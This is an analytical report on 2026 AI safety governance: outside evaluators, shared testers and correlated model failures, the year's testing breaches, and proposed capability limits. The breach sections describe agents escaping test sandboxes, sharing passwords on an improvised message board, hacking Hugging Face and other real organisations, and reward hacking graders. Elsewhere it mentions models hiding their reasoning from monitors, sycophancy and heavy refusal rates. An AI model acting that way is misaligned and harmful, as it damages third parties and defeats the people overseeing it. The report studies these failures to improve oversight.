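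Critics say this isn't what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Both kinds of access matter because outsiders often don't know what to ask for until an employee mentions it. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

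Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the programme a retreat from the pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack. The three may have a grievance, but the published terms support their main point. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four tasks includes checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, the first job on Amodei's list.

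Goodfire's independence is a separate question. Under Anthropic's stated rule, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in Anthropic or depend on it. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI once considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favour.

Under Anthropic's version, METR can't see the architecture of the models, and Mowshowitz thinks neither company has delivered full employee-like access, because giving it is expensive and exposes trade secrets. Still, METR has been willing to publish unwelcome findings. In May 2026, before it had this access, it reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and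 METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and other problems.

### How much was due to Anthropic's example?

OpenAI's 2023 framework is the clearest case of possible imitation. It appeared three months after Anthropic's, before the Seoul summit and any of the state laws, though both companies could have taken the idea from METR. Most later adopters had promised governments at Seoul that they would publish a framework. Meta published its framework in February 2025, the month of the next summit, in Paris, so a public deadline explains its timing better than a slow response to recruits does.

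Altman's pledge on evaluators came too quickly for recruits or customers to have caused it. The companies had good reason to act together that September. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, congressional elections were less than two months away, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. OpenAI linked its evaluators to the Accord when it announced them in November.

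Political pressure can explain why the companies acted, but not why they chose this measure. They could have offered more system cards or a new testing fund instead. Amodei had made a specific proposal, and three rivals responded to it by name or in his words. So Anthropic probably influenced what the companies promised more than whether they promised anything.

The race to the top has had much less effect on some other developers. Mistral and Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments but still had no safety framework in mid-2026. A company that seldom competes with Anthropic for researchers or customers loses little by ignoring its example. This is a serious gap in the argument, because some practices protect the public only if every capable developer follows them, and the companies under the least competitive pressure would not adopt them.

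Companies can copy weaker practices too. Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, in that order, added exceptions based on competitors' conduct. The order doesn't prove that one company copied another, since all three faced the same competition. But the mechanism Amodei describes should also spread weaker practices, because if the company with the best reputation for safety relaxes a promise, its rivals can relax theirs with less fear of losing staff to it.

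A practice can also lose substance when the law requires it. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's separate document for SB 53 as a sign that companies will give regulators one text and keep another "for real". He also doubts that anyone could design a mandatory risk report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. Embedded evaluators with broad access could catch some of this by comparing the report with what happens inside the company, which is a good reason to want them.

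### Does the strategy also speed up the race?

Amodei admits that a company at the front of the field also speeds it up. Mowshowitz bases his main objection on this point. He argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to hurry towards superintelligence by building ever more powerful models, while also encouraging them to be more careful by setting an example. He thinks the added caution doesn't justify the added speed, because even Anthropic's precautions are far from adequate. If every company matched them, safeguards would still be inadequate and there would be less time to improve them.

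A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose imitation reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fraction *a*, and the extra speed increases it by a fraction *b*. The strategy makes the world safer only if

(1 − *a*)(1 + *b*) < 1.

If imitation cuts the risk by 20%, the strategy fails once haste adds more than 25%. Mowshowitz believes that imitation reduces the risk only slightly. Amodei's answer implies that haste adds little risk, because many organisations can build powerful AI and the danger depends heavily on how they do it. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and since September he has argued that the whole industry should slow down.

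Both views of *b* have some support. The lead has changed hands so often that other companies would probably have kept advancing the frontier without Anthropic. But in Gan's model of the race, one more strong competitor still increases the danger.

The objection is harder to answer when applied to being in front. Amodei acknowledges that a company can lead a race to the top from behind, though with less force. Suppose, using invented numbers, that leading gives an *a* of 20% and a *b* of 15%, while second place gives 15% and 5%. The leader then reduces the risk by 8%, and the company in second place reduces it by about 11%. Anthropic's history suggests that second place may be enough. It published the first safety framework in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most capable model in the world, and OpenAI produced its own framework within three months.

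## What happens when developers share the same methods and testers?

When several developers rely on the same method or tester, one flaw can make them all fail together. Something like this happened in 2026, when models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' computers after one testing contractor left its test environment connected to the internet. Sharing methods and testers can also improve safety, because developers can pool what they learn and fix a fault everywhere at once.

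### The arithmetic of correlated failure

Suppose four developers each have a 5% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one developer fails is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, and the chance that all four fail is 0.05⁴, or about 0.0006%. If the developers instead share everything that affects whether they fail, they all fail or all succeed together, so the chance that at least one fails and the chance that all four fail are both 5%. Sharing therefore makes it less than a third as likely that any developer fails, but 8,000 times as likely that all four do.

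Real companies fall between these extremes. The middle row of the table shows an example with a 1% chance of a shared flaw that makes all four companies fail. The rest of each company's 5% risk is independent of the others.

| | At least one fails | All four fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 18.5% | 0.0006% |
| 1% chance of a shared flaw | 16.1% | 1.0% |
| Perfect correlation | 5% | 5% |

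A small flaw shared by several developers accounts for almost all the risk that all their systems fail together, but it barely changes how often any failure occurs. A regulator who only counted incidents could easily miss it.

The expected number of failures is the same in every row (0.2 a year), so the effect of sharing depends on the kind of harm. If a single escaped model could cause a catastrophe, correlation helps by making it less likely that any developer fails. If the world can cope as long as one developer still has a trustworthy model, correlation hurts by making it more likely that all four fail together. A better shared method only partly solves this problem. If it cut each company's risk to 2%, there could still be a 2% chance of all four failing.

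When companies choose a method, they have little reason to consider the wider effects of many developers using the same one. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) concerns "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers use the same model. It cites a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user and still leave society worse off than varied, less precise judgements would.

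### What the leading developers share

The developers train their models in similar ways, with much of the same internet text, the same basic design, and rewards for many of the same kinds of answer. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader often decides whether the model has succeeded, so the model can learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI describes it as present "in all current frontier LLMs" in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack. In one example from the report, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to copy it, and training rewarded the agent for doing so.

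Developers also look for misconduct in similar places. OpenAI and Anthropic both search the reasoning that their frontier models write out before answering for signs of cheating. This worked well after the Hugging Face attack, because the models had written openly about trying to deceive the automatic graders. But a model may learn to hide its reasoning if training rewards or penalises what it writes there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that a fraction of the company's training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised this text. Outside testers often read the same text, so a model that hid its reasoning could evade them as well as the developer.

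Several developers also use the same outside testers, including METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Irregular, a commercial contractor that tests AI models' hacking skills, has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. A shared tester can carry lessons from one company to another, but a danger that its method misses may go undetected at every company it works with.

### Do different companies' models make the same mistakes?

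Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

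The best models made the most similar errors. According to the regression on the first dataset, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agree on about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points. A Google model and one from a company called Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

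Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with 20 employers, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If the employers chose independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, about 20% got no interview.

Shared errors affect safety because developers increasingly use one model to grade or monitor another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity between models as

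(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

In the simplest version of this measure, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to distinguish between different wrong answers and to use the probability a model gives each option.

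Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether 39 models had answered 8,707 questions correctly. The judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for the judged models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model from Alibaba judged a smaller Qwen to be right 71% of the time and Meta's Llama 67%, though on multiple-choice versions of the questions the smaller Qwen scored 41% and Llama 51%. The researchers also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. A developer that uses a rival's model to check its own may therefore get a less independent check than it expects.

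More recent models still share errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) gave ten tests to 38 models, including GPT-5.6. It also collected the models' answers to open-ended prompts and used a compression program to detect patterns shared by pairs of models. Shared failure averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most patterns in common and 0.086 for those with the fewest, where 0 means no more shared failure than chance. Whether two models' answers had similar meanings made almost no difference. The link between shared patterns and shared failures is fairly weak, but it might help a developer choose a more independent monitor.

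Whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that conclusions can change drastically with this baseline and with the models and questions studied. For instance, most models get hard questions wrong, even if they have nothing else in common. Tieman and Markou's baseline accounts for tempting wrong answers, but it uses one overall error rate per model, so differences in question difficulty could explain some of the excess agreement they found.

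*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and finds that the models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because each outcome is the same for both. The correlations are therefore little evidence that the models share a particular weakness.

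Together, these experiments are good evidence that answers from two companies' models aren't independent. But they mostly use exam-style questions, so they don't establish that safety training fails in the same way at different companies. The incidents of 2026 are more direct evidence on that point.

### The testing breaches of 2026

All the incidents in the table began with tests of hacking skill. In a typical test, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a simulated computer network and find a hidden piece of information. Testers switch off some of the model's safeguards for these tests.

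| Developer and model | Who ran the test | Internet access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Blocked, but the agents got around the controls | Break-in at Hugging Face |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Irregular's environment | Open by mistake | Break-ins at three organisations |
| OpenAI: model not named | Irregular | Open by mistake | Break-in at a real website |
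| Meta: model not named | Irregular | Open by mistake | Break-in at an outside organisation |
| Google: a version of Gemini | Irregular | Open by mistake | Break-ins at three companies |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol; Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5 | UK AI Security Institute | Open on purpose | Unauthorised actions on real internet services |

The Hugging Face attack was the most sophisticated. OpenAI's agents found a previously unknown flaw in one of OpenAI's internal software services and used it to reach the internet. They had also turned the service into a message board to share tools and passwords. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test, so they broke into parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July, using login details they found in public places.

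Some of the test's 898 tasks may have been impossible. There were 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI believes that such tasks pushed the agents to look for other routes.

Irregular had no part in that attack, but it has been linked to other breaches involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) names Irregular as the owner of the environment in all three cases, and OpenAI (2026) names it in the case of the website. Google mentioned only a "training partner", but Irregular confirmed to Axios that the same security issues were behind the Gemini breaches (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). For Meta, the link comes from Irregular and the press. Semafor's *Hacks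 put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular was testing Meta's model, and ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* adds that Irregular attributed the breach to the issue Anthropic had disclosed.

The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that a system belonged to a real company but continued the attack and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 noted in its reasoning that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but concluded that it was in a simulation and published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers. Anthropic's newest model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real, and Google says Gemini stopped too.

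The British institute had provided internet access so that the agents could download tools. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those two, the model used an access key that another company's agent had left in public. This danger differs from a shared flaw because one developer's failure gave another developer's model a new opportunity.

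### Was the common cause a supplier, a method or capability?

Irregular's mistake best explains why four companies had such similar breaches. It left the internet connection open, and in tests of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models, the fictional target shared its name with a real company or website. The developers were also at fault. The earliest breach that Anthropic found dates from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection until late July, when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. If any of the four companies had checked the connection earlier, it could have alerted the others through Irregular, which did contact OpenAI and Google after Anthropic's discovery.

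But a better contractor would not have prevented every incident. OpenAI's agents would still have attacked Hugging Face, and two companies' models would still have broken the limits of the British test. Something else must explain why models from different developers kept going into other people's computers while trying to complete a test.

Irregular tested both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with instructions that incorrectly said the models had no internet access. This gave the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated. Anthropic now wants testers to give an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" instead of describing the environment.

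Training probably also contributed. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe surrounding systems became more common over the training runs behind its research model, sometimes because the grader rewarded them. Some of this training took place while agents could use the improvised message board and reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the research model drove most of the attack. This suggests that what the model learned in training mattered more than its size.

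Anthropic tested the idea by training a large Claude model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. It then ran the model through simulations of the summer's incidents, in which another AI model made up the results of each action. The retrained model broke out of its simulated environment and attacked outside systems. Neither the original model nor several of Anthropic's public ones misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment shows that flawed tasks can produce this conduct, but not that they caused the actual breaches. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it credits its efforts to remove such tasks with making its own products safer. That spring, it had flagged more than 10% of its training tasks for cheating or other faults, so the problem was not confined to OpenAI.

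Anthropic's explanation of its incidents changed. On 30 July it said they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later it blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: the models explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

Growing capability made these weaknesses more dangerous. An open connection does no damage if the model can't break into anything, and the Hugging Face attack required skills that earlier models lacked. Capability explains the other breaches less well. The models in Irregular's tests used basic techniques such as guessing passwords, and Anthropic found unauthorised access in only six of the runs it reviewed, about one in 23,500. Anthropic's newest model also behaved best, though the company cautions that three incidents are too few to establish a trend.

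So Irregular's error was the shared cause of the four companies' breaches in its environment, while similar training and test design probably explain much of the models' behaviour in all the incidents. Changing contractors would fix only the error. Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a better way to contain them. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow common rules, which include checking the environment before each test and using an automatic monitor that can stop a run.

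Common rules should make breaches rarer, but they could also spread any mistake in the rules to every tester. If the testers all used similar models as monitors, for example, those monitors could all miss the same breaches. OpenAI recommends several overlapping, independent controls. Developers and testers could apply the same principle across the industry by agreeing on what to prevent but using different tools to detect it.

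### What outsiders can examine

Independent researchers might catch mistakes that developers and their regular testers share, but developers control much of the access they need. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, studied the Hugging Face attack and wrote a 91-page report. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. By OpenAI's own account, agents had been using a message board since May, and on 27 June its staff traced suspicious activity to the hacking test but let the test continue. The limits excluded much of the evidence on how the behaviour developed and why OpenAI didn't stop it sooner.

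OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's findings from pre-release tests. METR (2026) disclosed that its report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff, so readers can't know what OpenAI would have blocked.

Small evaluators publish unflattering results. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biological requests, while the best models in the same test refused more than 90%. SecureBio also thanks OpenAI in the report for the opportunity to test the model. It needs such invitations to test models before release, which gives it a reason to avoid offending developers even if they never ask it to change a report.

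A commercial tester has a reason to please the companies that pay it, particularly when there are so few. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all clients of Irregular, and a tester that loses one of them can't easily replace it with a similar developer. Companies might also hesitate to criticise a tester they share, since its mistakes reflect on their own supervision. Google learned of the Gemini breaches in late July but confirmed them publicly only in September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Google said there had been no damage and compared the episode to a bug bounty. The comparison is weak because companies that offer bug bounties invite people to look for faults.

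Even a well-funded tester is far smaller than its clients. Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025. Based on an estimate by Tom's Hardware, Anthropic spends that much on research computing in less than three days.

Academics can study models' answers fairly cheaply, but they know much less about how companies made the models. Kim and colleagues could compare the size and design of open models but often lacked these details for proprietary ones. Goel and colleagues used nine models as judges, all with downloadable weights. Tieman and Markou inferred similarities from models' writing partly because they couldn't examine the internals of closed systems. Academics couldn't have used any of these methods to warn the public about OpenAI's research model, because OpenAI never released it.

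Goel and colleagues ask developers to publish each model's answers to individual test questions alongside its overall score. This would take little effort and let outsiders measure shared errors among the leading closed models. To repeat Anthropic's experiment on flawed training tasks, however, outsiders would need the tasks, a large model and enough computing power to retrain it.

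## Can the leading companies agree on safety limits?

The leading AI companies have agreed to share some safety information and let outsiders assess their safeguards, but by early December 2026 they had not agreed on any limit that would force one of them to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want such limits. Anthropic wants the law to impose them, while OpenAI has proposed a cap on capability without saying where to set it or who would enforce it.

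### Why a small group helps, and what gets in its way

An agreement among a few companies is more likely to hold because fewer companies can break it. If each company has a 90% chance of keeping its promise, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep it is 73% with three companies and 28% with twelve. A small group is also easier to monitor. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so one evaluator can already see part of what two of the three leaders do.

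But companies can hide some of the conduct that matters most. Rivals can see whether a company has released a model, but not whether its researchers are using an unreleased model to design the next one, so a promise to delay a release is much easier to check than a promise to slow down research. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

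ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) names profit, competition with China and President Trump's opposition as further obstacles. An agreement among the leading companies would also leave out their competitors, some of which are only months behind.

### What the companies have done together

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the members agreed to tell one another about exploitable flaws in their models, threats such as attempts to break into their systems, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Each company has a reason to take part because it gains from the others' warnings. The agreement doesn't oblige anyone to delay a model, and because the members share the information privately, outsiders can't judge how useful it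 has been.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at least as well aligned as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse and were more willing to help simulated users with harmful plans. Every model except o3 sometimes flattered users or agreed with them too readily.

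OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test for made-up facts. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more but also made more mistakes. The Claude models kept to a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, while o3 and o4-mini generally resisted jailbreaks better.

These results are more credible than a company's tests of its own models, because each company had a commercial interest in finding the other's faults, and Anthropic published a result that favoured its rival. But customers were already using all the tested models, so the exercise couldn't have stopped their release. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking terms of service that forbid using Claude to build competing products.

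In July 2026, 1,134 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies made a more ambitious request in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, lists among the signatories Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior figures at Meta and Google DeepMind. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that the signatories wanted government backing for international cooperation on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. None of them promised to slow down.

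In the White House Accord, signed that September, company leaders promised internal controls and oversight by a board committee and outside auditors, but no court can enforce the agreement. Altman has since pointed to another part, in which the labs agreed to establish safety standards and best practices, as an opening for talks on common limits. So the companies have cooperated most readily where they had to give up little. The Accord could still be useful because it gives them a forum that the government approves of.

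### The proposals of 30 November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for American legislation, described in InfoQ's Chinese-language report *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). A frontier developer would have to assess the risks each time it started training a new model or using one internally. Government agencies or authorised testers would examine models for biological, hacking and loss-of-control dangers, and the government could halt training, internal use or release. Developers would have to accept embedded evaluators. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if a regulator extended the period, before using a significantly more powerful model to improve the capabilities of later ones. No developer could continue training or using a model above a set capability threshold unless its safeguards met a matching standard.

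Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered within hours in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
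|---|---|---|
| Limit on capability | Thresholds, each with required safeguards | Thresholds, each with required safeguards, and a moving limit relative to people |
| Limit on speed | 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successors | None specified |
| Measurement | Tests by government or authorised outsiders | Perplexity, with other tests |
| Enforcement | Law, including power to halt training or release | Not stated |

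The proposals overlap most on thresholds. OpenAI's goes further in one respect, because its limit could apply even to a perfectly aligned system. OpenAI reasons that people may be unable to control a system vastly beyond their understanding. But Constantin notes that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it or what would happen if one didn't. Altman himself calls the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

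Amodei's waiting period is the most specific limit in either proposal. Suppose developers now take 180 days to produce each new generation of models, and automation could cut this to 30. A 90-day wait before each generation could help build the next would bring the total to 120 days per generation. Progress would then be a quarter as fast as without the rule, but still faster than today. Developers could also keep using older models during the wait, which would reduce the slowdown.

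This supports an objection from Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI. Common Dreams (2026) quotes him as saying that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". The wait would prevent only the fastest forms of self-improvement, so someone who thinks the present pace is already too fast needs a stricter rule.

Some politicians want limits set by law. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to the proposals the same day by promoting a bill he and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced in September. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January.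 But Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Congress would need his signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to enact either version.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

A common limit needs a common measure. Computing power is easy to count, but developers keep finding ways to build better models with less of it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes measuring how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, its log-perplexity is

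−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 scored about 0.91, with lower scores meaning better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and GPT-4 gave it 40%. A model that scored about 0.76, equivalent to 47%, began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, equivalent to about 50%, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be.

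He wants developers to promise not to pass an agreed perplexity score until they can understand and monitor their models better. For example, they might first need a replacement for the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. Unlike a limit based on specific abilities, a perplexity limit might catch dangers that no one has thought to test for.

Comparing companies' models is difficult because each model divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with the logarithms of their probabilities adding up to −200 for each. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the first scores 0.8 per token and the second 1.0. Dividing the total by the passage's length in bytes, the units in which computers store text, removes this difference. Companies would still need to agree on which text to use, since some kinds, such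 as computer code, are usually more predictable than conversation. They would also have to keep the text out of the training data, because a model trained on it will predict it too well.

Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison between companies' models is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison was unusually easy because the two companies' models already divided text into tokens the same way. Anthropic has published no comparable score. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, suggests that securities law may be the reason, because Anthropic is in a quiet period until 14 December following its share sale.

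An even bigger problem is that perplexity measures only pre-training. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki admitting that written reasoning greatly improves what a model can do without reducing its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though OpenAI released GPT-5.2 almost three years later and it is far more capable.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). If the same were true of closed frontier models, a cap would slow their progress from about 14 points a year to about 7. Ivanov is unsure that it would be, particularly because companies under a cap would put more effort into other kinds of training.

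Companies now want low perplexity scores because they show progress, but a cap would give companies close to the limit a reason to report misleadingly high ones. They could do this by choosing a test text that their model predicts badly, so outsiders would have to choose the text and run the test. Even then, perplexity would work better as a warning that a model needs closer examination than as the only limit on what a company may build.

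### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by weighing their harm to competition against their benefits. They treat a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", meaning companies can't defend them by pointing to their benefits.

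If OpenAI tells Anthropic how to detect a hidden flaw in a model, both companies can still build and sell whatever they like, and their products may improve. But if they agree not to train stronger models before June, customers get less than competition would have given them. According to an analysis on the legal website Lawfare, a court could regard such a coordinated pause as a limit on output, which would make it illegal per se.

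Even if a court weighed the benefits of the pause, arguing that it was for safety might not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that a defendant can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies could argue that their case was different because they were developing a safety standard, but they would be taking a considerable risk, since breaking section 1 can be a crime and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

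*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause certain work, and other developers should be told and pause related work too. They would all resume once they had met set safety thresholds. In the mildest of the paper's four versions, each company decides for itself and only public pressure pushes it to pause. The other three rely on an advance agreement between companies, a common auditor's results or a law. According to Lawfare, the scheme's antitrust risk depends on how much commitment it requires.

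The promises a company can rely on most are therefore the ones that carry the most legal risk. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, and considers how American policy could allow it. The companies could ask the Justice Department for a letter stating whether it would challenge their plan, though such a letter wouldn't stop private lawsuits. Congress could grant an exemption, or it could impose the limit itself, so that the companies would be obeying a law rather than agreeing with one another. They can lawfully lobby for such a law together.

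Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman said that month that OpenAI didn't have to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Both can be right, because companies need no exemption to publish their perplexity scores or to pause on their own, but they probably do need one to promise each other to slow down.

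The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces both competition and consumer-protection law, is already investigating the industry. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the inquiry covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, and Axios described it as a probe into AI safety. The FTC could therefore question both the companies' safety practices and any agreement among them to strengthen those practices.

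### Who would benefit from the rules?

David Sacks made his charge of regulatory capture more specific after Amodei's November essay. Amodei had written that the rules he supports fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. Sacks replied that sample legislation Anthropic was circulating in Congress covered any model trained with 10^25 operations, about 1% of what he says today's frontier models use. He added that later training counted toward the total, so a start-up that adapted an open-weight model of that size could face audits, embedded evaluators and the risk of a court-ordered pause. Large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small companies.

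Anthropic's policy framework from earlier in 2026 would have exempted such a start-up. According to The Decoder, it covered only developers that passed the 10^25 threshold and also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Sacks's objection is strong if the sample legislation leaves out the revenue and spending conditions, but weak otherwise. There is also a good reason to set the computing threshold below the 10^26 operations that Sacks notes California and New York use. By Epoch's speculative estimate, even GPT-5 fell below that level.

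*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies instead of trying to define dangerous models, partly because technical thresholds go out of date quickly. This would answer much of Sacks's complaint, but according to a second Lawfare article, start-ups dispute that revenue exemptions spare them the regulatory burden.

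Open-weight developers also worry that a rule requiring monitoring after release would amount to a ban on publishing powerful models, because nobody can monitor every downloaded copy. Such a ban would help companies that sell closed models, which fits Mistral's complaint that a few companies would be deciding what is safe for everyone else. The counterargument is that a model can be dangerous even if its developer is small or gives it away. A law could reduce the unfairness by applying the same danger threshold to open and closed models and exempting all models below it.

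Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI suspects that there will be too little regulation. He agrees with much of Amodei's essay but says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, the draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock proposes writing a strong bill based on Amodei's principles and seeing whether Anthropic supports it. This is a fair test, particularly since Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities.

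Sacks and Bullock could both be partly right, since Anthropic could favour rules that burden newcomers and still resist rules that would bind Anthropic itself. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project add that regulators don't know how to reliably determine how dangerous a model will become. They fear that companies would continue as before, but with official approval.

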